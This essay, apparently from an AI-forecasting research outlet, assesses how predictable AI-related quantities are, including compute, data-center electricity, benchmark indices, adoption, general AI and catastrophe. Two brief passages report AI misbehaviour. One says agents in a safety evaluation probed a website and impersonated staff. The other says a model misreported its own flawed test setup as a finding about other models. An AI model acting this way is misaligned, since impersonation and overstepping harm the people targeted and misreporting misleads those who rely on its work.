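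Those figures, together with tests of what AI can do, would distinguish between explanations that GDP alone cannot. If AI becomes as capable as in the rapid scenario but people use it for only a tenth of their work, slow adoption is holding growth back, as economists expected, and growth may still pick up later. If people use it for a quarter of their work and productivity growth stays near 2%, bottlenecks are limiting growth, and history was a good guide. If productivity growth passes 3.2% and keeps rising for several years, economists relied too much on the past.

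An earlier sign would be economists repeatedly raising their forecasts for the rapid scenario as AI improves, which would mean their original forecasts were probably too close to the historical average.

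## Which quantities and events about AI can be forecast

Forecasters will learn little about AI from GDP growth to 2030, so they need other targets. Some are fairly predictable a year or two ahead, such as the world's stock of AI chips and the electricity that data centers use. For others, such as when general AI will arrive, nobody has a usable forecast.

A quantity or event is easier to forecast when someone measures it regularly, it changes steadily, many independent contributors make it up, people agree on its definition, and no single decision can change the result. The table applies these five conditions to twelve targets. Its last column gives a rough judgment of how far ahead a forecast is still more useful than a simple baseline or a guess.

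| Target | Conditions it lacks | Record | Usable horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train the largest models | many contributors | OpenAI's growth rate for 2012 to 2018 did not last | 1 to 2 years |
| Stock of AI chips | many contributors | grew 2.6-fold in the past year | 1 to 2 years |
| Data-center electricity | steady change, if AI's share grows quickly | within about 2% one year ahead | 3 to 4 years |
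| Index over many benchmarks | many contributors, a fixed scale | within 1 point after three months, 6 points off after five | 6 to 12 months |
| Score on one benchmark | many contributors, steady change | errors of 2% to 24% in the best survey, far larger in others | about 6 months |
| AI companies' revenue | many contributors, steady change | 47% too low a year ahead | about 6 months |
| Adoption at work | a settled definition | 4% forecast, 5.7% actual | 1 to 2 years |
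| Employment | none, until AI can replace many workers | some skill on unemployment a year ahead | about 1 year |
| GDP | none, until AI is a large part of the economy | growth off by about 1 point a year, no skill after 6 to 18 months | 5 years for the level, with little information about AI |
| Date of a named discovery | nearly all | 28 years too late for the Navier–Stokes problem | none for the date, about a year for a probability |
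| Date of general AI | all five | the median moved by about 25 years in one year | none |
| Catastrophe | all five | no outcomes to score | none, except for warning signs |

### Computing power and electricity

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. In 2018 OpenAI calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, now puts the growth at fivefold a year. Over five years the old rate gives an increase of about 200,000-fold and the newer one about 3,000-fold, so a five-year forecast that extended OpenAI's trend would have been more than 60 times too high. The early runs were cheap, which is probably why developers could scale them up so quickly for a while.

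The computing power used by the largest training runs can't grow fivefold a year indefinitely either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, puts the past year's growth in total compute capacity at 2.6-fold. If the largest run now uses 2% of the world's AI computing power and both growth rates continue, that share would almost double every year and reach 100% in about six years.

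Spending has a similar limit. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, and that spending has been growing fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate would take it from about $40 billion a year to about $2.6 trillion, roughly a twelfth of today's US GDP. In a study that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI extrapolated the compute, power and data used in training to 2030 and judged that developers could probably overcome each bottleneck it examined. Even if that is right, spending in 2030 depends on whether investors keep paying. Next year's spending is safer to forecast because companies have already ordered many of the chips and started constructing the buildings.

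A forecast of AI hardware needs to define what it measures. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure also accounts for memory and for how quickly chips exchange data, which matter a lot when a model works through a long task. If both rates held for two years, agent capacity would grow 21-fold and compute capacity 7-fold, so a forecast that says only "AI hardware" could be right by one measure and wrong by a factor of three by the other.

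The price of using AI also follows a trend, and Epoch AI finds that it is falling by a factor of 13, or 92%, a year. The fastest decline in Farmer and Lafond's collection of technologies was about 57% a year, for DNA sequencing. Prices that fell faster in that collection also tended to fall more erratically, so a forecast that extends the AI price trend should give a very wide range.

Data centers' electricity use is easier to forecast. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and would use about 945 in 2030. Growth at a constant annual percentage rate between those figures gives 476 for 2025. The IEA later put the actual figure at about 485, so the projection was about 2% too low. A forecast of no change from 2024 would have been 14% too low.

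An earlier IEA projection looks less accurate. In January 2024, the agency's central case was that data centers and cryptocurrency mining would together use just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, within a range of 620 to 1,050. If data centers' use grows by 17% in 2026, as it did in 2025, it will reach about 570 terawatt-hours. For the central case to be right, mining would then have to use about 230, twice the agency's estimate for 2022. The total will probably still fall within the range.

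In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centers would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, only 6% more than it had projected 19 months earlier. The forecast is stable partly because most of a data center's equipment lasts for years and power grids limit how fast companies can build. But AI is a small, fast-growing part of the total, as it was of Taiwan's GDP. Suppose AI used a fifth of data centers' electricity in 2025 and everything else grows by 8% a year. The total in 2030 would be about 930 terawatt-hours if AI's use grows by 30% a year, and about 1,300 if it grows by 50%. Total growth in the first year would differ by only four percentage points, so an accurate forecast for that year is weak evidence that the 2030 forecast is right.

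### Epoch's index of many benchmarks

Developers soon reach the top score on a single benchmark, so Epoch AI combines more than fifty of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each benchmark a difficulty and each model a capability, and estimates both from published scores:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (capability − difficulty)))

Here *s* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI doesn't have to run new tests, and it can compare models that have no tests in common. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150.

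Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. All of them were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line rises by 14 points a year, and all 13 models are within about two points of it.

The trend line stayed accurate for a few more months. Its forecast for early September was a little over 165, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Its forecast for November was 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. That six-point miss equals about five months of progress at the usual pace. It was the trend's most visible failure, but a no-change forecast from June would have been more than 11 points too low, so the trend still had a skill of about 0.5.

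Part of the six-point gap may come from a change in the scale. Epoch introduced a new statistical method on November 4, five days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and older models' scores had also been changing as new results came in. GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 to 169 without any change to the model. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 126 in the data behind the line, while Globaia now gives 122. If the new method lowers the scores of old models and raises those of recent ones, the old line is no longer the right comparison. Economists face the same problem when agencies revise GDP.

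The index has sped up over the longer record. Before reasoning models, it rose by about 6 points a year. Extending that older line from February 2025 to November 2026 gives about 146, which is 28 points too low. The date and size of the change depend on the data and method. An earlier Epoch AI estimate had the pace rising from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. Epoch AI also looked for a break in four separate measures of capability and found one in three of them. The fourth, a set of unusual programming problems, fitted a single straight line. This may be because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, but it also had only about a year of earlier data, which makes a change harder to detect.

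One number can also hide differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, a gap as large as the one that made Fable 5.2 look exceptional.

### Scores that cannot pass 100%

A forecaster who wants a particular benchmark's score has to deal with its ceiling. A straight line will eventually pass 100%, and so will a score that keeps doubling. The usual solution is to extrapolate the log-odds, which for a score *p* are

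log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 75% has 1.1 and 98% has 3.9. Log-odds have no upper limit, so they can keep rising steadily without the score ever reaching 100%. Under the formula behind Epoch's index, if capability rises steadily, so do the log-odds on every benchmark.

Suppose a score starts at 5% and its log-odds rise by 1 every six months. The table compares the result with two simpler methods that start from the same first two scores:

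| Months | Steady log-odds | Straight line | Constant percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 12 | 28% | 20% | 31% |
| 18 | 51% | 28% | 78% |
| 24 | 74% | 35% | over 100% |
| 36 | 96% | 50% | over 100% |

At low scores, the log-odds method gives nearly constant percentage growth, so Todd's panelists were wrong to add points instead of multiplying. In the middle of the range, it gives nearly a straight line. Near the maximum score, progress looks slow even though the models are still improving at the same rate.

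The method worked on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Fable 5 scored 88%. OpenAI and Anthropic released these models 47 days apart. Extending a straight line through the two scores by three months gives an impossible 113%. Doing the same in log-odds gives 97.6%, exactly the score that Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports for GPT-6 Astra. The match was partly luck. If GPT-5.5 had scored 72% or 78%, the forecast would have been 98.2% or 96.7%, and a score of 96.7% means nearly twice as many failures as 98.2%.

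Forecasting in log-odds does not solve the problem of scarce data. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects well enough for a paying client to accept the work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best result was 2.5% at the benchmark's release and 15.8% in July 2026. If that gain repeats over the same length of time, a straight line gives 29%, log-odds give 58% and constant percentage growth gives almost 100%. The choice of recent score matters as much as the method. Fable 5 scored 15.8%, while the next-best model, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier, scored 8.3%. Using that score instead, the log-odds forecast is 24%.

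### Events with no series behind them

A named discovery either happens or does not, so it leaves no trend to extend. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about 28 years earlier than researchers expected, and a proof of another Millennium Prize problem, on Yang–Mills theory, followed within weeks. Physicists use this theory to describe the forces inside atoms. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version in November, when OpenAI had not yet released the 1,147-page written proof. The date of a discovery depends on the resolution criteria, because the computer-checked proof, the written proof and the prize will all have different dates. The prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication.

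Forecasters can do better by counting discoveries. Suppose a list has 50 open problems and AI has a 20% chance of solving each one next year. The expected number solved is 10, and if the outcomes were independent, the typical error would be about 3. But one better model could solve many of the problems, so the outcomes are correlated. If the correlation between any two is 0.2, the typical error is about 9. A count is still more useful than a date, because it gives forecasters a result every year that they can use to correct themselves.

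For general AI, even people who follow the same models disagree about whether it already exists. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that it did, according to Latent Space. Two months later the business professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" general AI, or "jagged AGI", as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports. (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence.)

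Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Demis Hassabis, who runs it, also mean different things by AGI. Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to a November 2026 report on the news site Digg. He means roughly a system that can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do. Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, *The Free Press Journal* reported in October, but his definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. Hardly any human could pass that test. It would also require someone to train a strong model on a small amount of old text, so a forecast question based on it might never resolve even if a system with those abilities existed.

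A group's median forecast can therefore change even if nobody learns anything new about AI. Suppose 100 people all agree that AI will match a typical person's thinking in 2028 and the best scientists' in 2034. If 51 of them take "general AI" to mean the first and the rest take it to mean the second, the median forecast is 2028. If two of the 51 switch to the second meaning, the median becomes 2034. Metaculus avoids this problem by writing out its criteria, but they include a robot that can assemble a scale model of a car, so its median of April 2030 isn't comparable with either of the Google DeepMind forecasts.

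Catastrophe is even harder to forecast, because forecasters get almost no feedback. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 5%. The chance of ten years without one is about 90% under the first estimate and 60% under the second, so a decade without a catastrophe favors the first by only 1.5 to 1. Forecasters' records on easier questions don't show whose estimate to trust either, since accuracy on short-range questions in the 2022 tournament had no correlation with estimates of catastrophe.

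Smaller incidents happen often enough to count. In November, Epoch AI reported three incidents from the previous month in which AI agents in an outside safety evaluation probed its website and impersonated its staff, without reaching any private data. Forecasters could predict the yearly number of such incidents, but only if someone set a rule for what to include and companies disclosed their cases. Otherwise, a rise might mean only that companies were disclosing more.

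### Whether the predictable targets are the important ones

One could object that this selects targets because they are easy to forecast, not because they are useful. Stocks of chips and benchmark averages are predictable, but most people want to know when AI will do their jobs or become dangerous.

Epoch's own work is good evidence for the objection. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. In October the two leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average, and a person who submitted any of their work would have had to redo it. In one task Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to write that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then reported this as a finding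 about the models' abilities.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. The two in the title roughly tie on Epoch's index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the real tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Neither met the standard for employees. OpenAI's best model had gained about five points on the index since September, but its average on the tasks was the same as in October. If the October and November tasks were comparable, even a perfect forecast of the index would not have shown that performance on the tasks would stay flat.

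Averages also don't show which tasks people can hand over. If a model meets 65% of the requirements on each of 11 tasks, people can't hand over any of them. Another model might meet all the requirements on six of the tasks and only 23% on the other five. Its average is also 65%, but people can hand over more than half of the tasks to it.

Benchmarks built to resemble paid work are only a partial guide to AI's usefulness at work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them, including the Remote Labor Index. They expect progress on these tests to track real usefulness, but the tasks are so self-contained that even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole job. The choice of tasks also affects which model leads. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks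 from 11 fields. They left out government and real estate because they expect AI's effects to concentrate elsewhere.

The objection is right about particular targets but doesn't show that important things are inherently unpredictable. AI's job performance has been hard to forecast partly because nobody measured it. An essay published by Epoch AI proposes that people choose tasks they do at work and regularly test new models on them. After a few years, forecasters would have a series of results to extrapolate. But the testers would have to keep the old tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because AI could now usually do it in one try. That makes sense for a test of the newest models, but it removes a success from the average.

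Some important quantities already have a record that forecasters can use. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. If the lag stays the same, a government can expect the cyberattack abilities of today's closed models to be freely available in about half a year, without having to predict when general AI will arrive.

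Everyone agrees that economy-wide totals such as GDP matter, but they are too coarse to show AI's early effects, and the official figures leave some of those effects out. Epoch AI estimates that US growth is about 0.3 percentage points higher than reported because the statistics miss value created by chip designers that don't own factories, mainly Nvidia. That is more than a third of the 0.8-point gap between economists' forecasts with and without rapid AI progress.

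### Making forecasts more useful

Forecasters can improve most of these forecasts by changing what they report, most simply by giving a range and checking how often past ranges contained the actual result. In the survey for the end of 2025, ranges meant to have an 80% chance of containing AI companies' revenue contained it only 58% of the time. If errors follow a bell curve, such ranges need to be about 1.6 times as wide. Revenue grows by multiplication, so the widening should apply to its logarithm, which turns a range of $10 billion to $25 billion into roughly $8 billion to $33 billion.

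A forecast range is most useful when the forecaster explains what would lead to the low and high ends. The IEA's 2025 report projected that data centers would use about 700 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2035 if AI spreads slowly and power is scarce, and about 1,700 if AI spreads quickly. A grid operator can then watch for signs of either case.

Conditional forecasts make such signs explicit. The forecaster names a trigger, says how likely it is in each possible future, and works out in advance what to believe if it happens. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance, as the economists did on average. As a trigger, the forecaster chooses AI assisting with more than 12% of work hours by the end of 2028, and gives this a 60% chance under rapid progress and a 10% chance otherwise. If it happens, the chance of rapid progress becomes

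(0.14 × 0.60) ÷ (0.14 × 0.60 + 0.86 × 0.10) = 49%

Writing this down beforehand makes it harder to explain away the evidence. A government could also use the trigger to decide when to start a safety review or retraining program, without first agreeing on when general AI will arrive.

Conditional forecasts have two drawbacks. Nobody can score them if the condition isn't met, so forecasters should choose some conditions that are likely to be met. They also don't show whether the condition causes the outcome. A government is more likely to restrict AI development when progress is alarmingly fast, so a forecast of high risk "if the government restricts AI" doesn't mean that the restriction would raise the risk.

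Resolution criteria for forecasts should name the data as well as the event. For Epoch's index, they should state which version counts and on what day, because a forecast that GPT-6 Astra would score below 168 was right in September but wrong in November. Epoch could help by keeping old versions available, as the Philadelphia Fed does with early GDP figures.

Short horizons and frequent updates help most where trends can break. Someone who refits the index's line after each record will notice a change of pace within a few new models, whereas a five-year forecast made in 2023 would still be based on the old rate. Frequent updates also reveal the common fault of revising too little at a time. If a forecast already reflects everything known, its next revision is as likely to go up as down, so four revisions in a row should all go the same way only about one time in eight. A forecaster who keeps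 moving a date earlier by a few months should probably make one large revision instead.

Some decisions depend on conditions further ahead than a short-range forecast covers. A power plant takes years to build, and a student choosing a profession may need to look decades ahead. People can still make these commitments in stages. A utility might secure land and grid connections for the high-demand case now, which is fairly cheap, and order turbines only when data centers' electricity use passes a preset level.
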